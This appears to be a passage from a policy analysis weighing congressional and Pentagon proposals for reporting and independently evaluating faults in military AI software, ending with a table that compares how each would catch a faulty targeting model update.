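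The Pentagon is most likely to object that the proposals would delay releases. Most of the reporting proposals would not, because companies would report while the software was already in use. The objection is stronger against Gillibrand's June bill, which would let the secretary notify Congress up to 48 hours after an emergency deployment but makes no similar exception to the senior approval requirement. Allowing temporary releases in an emergency would address this while keeping the requirement.

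Leaks are a serious risk for any central record of faults. An enemy who learned that the aid confused lorries with tanks could park lorries as decoys. The June bill and the House draft both require procedures to protect such information, and committees could receive a summary while the technical details stayed on a classified system. Keeping no record would be a poor defence, because an enemy may still find the weakness by experiment, and the people able to repair it would not know about it.

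The cost of evaluators looks modest. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 48 costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the total would be $14.4 million a year, or 1.8% of the combined ceilings of the four July 2025 agreements. Finding qualified people is harder than finding the money, because AI companies also want to hire them.

Some critics would expect the reports to produce paperwork that nobody understands. Eight companies certifying every 90 days would send about 32 certificates a year, and a signature does not show that an official has examined the evidence. Certificates would still have some use, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime and investigators could check the statements later, but they would do nothing about honest mistakes. The reports would be more useful if they included results from tests that the government could repeat, and if evaluators read the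 reports.

Heavy reporting rules might deter new suppliers, which OTAs are partly meant to attract. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* argued that the House programme's definitions were very broad, and that companies might hesitate to share unfinished models if they had to report every weakness. Congress could address most of this concern by requiring reports only on versions that soldiers use or are about to use. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a small vendor's model can be part of a large weapon programme. The integrator could file the reports on the vendor's behalf.

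Reporting duties also penalise companies that look for faults. A vendor that tests thoroughly will have more faults to report than one that does not, so it may seem less safe to a customer who can drop it. Protecting vendors that report honestly helps, but independent tests help more, because they find faults whether or not the vendor has looked for them.

### The proposals compared

The table shows how each proposal would apply to the faulty targeting model. The last row describes the military evaluators outlined above, which Congress would have to create.

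| Proposal | When it would reveal the fault | Who would have access | Independence | Power to stop the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Soon after use begins, if the company finds the fault and considers it material | Pentagon officials, through company reports | Low, because companies report on themselves | No new power beyond the Pentagon's own |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Before a first deployment; for later versions, within 14 days of discovery if the fault counts as an incident | Pentagon officials, and the armed services committees in summary | Moderate, because senior officials approve but belong to the department | A senior official can refuse the first deployment, but perhaps not an update |
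| House incident programme | Soon after use begins, if someone reports it; Congress learns yearly | A designated Pentagon official, with access to logs | Moderate, because the official can be outside the programme | Yes, until staff make any planned fixes, if the fault needs a department-wide response |
| ARI's certification | Before the award; for later versions, only with a new card | The armed forces and Congress, through the model card | Depends on who checks the card | Can block an award but not a later update |
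| Toh and Ayoub's continuous oversight | Potentially before use, with notice of each update | Reviewers, with more information for Congress and the public | High, if the reviewers are outside the programme | Depends on the rules Congress adopts |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably not, though they may find general faults before release | Outside evaluators, and the public after redactions | Moderate, because access depends on the company | None |
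| Draft SAFE AI Act | Probably not, though evaluators may find general faults before release | Government evaluators inside companies | High with respect to the company | The government could block a dangerous model |
| Resident military evaluators | Before use, if they test the complete system | Cleared evaluators at the vendor and the programme office | High, if they belong to DOT&E and can brief Congress | A short hold, which the deputy secretary can override |
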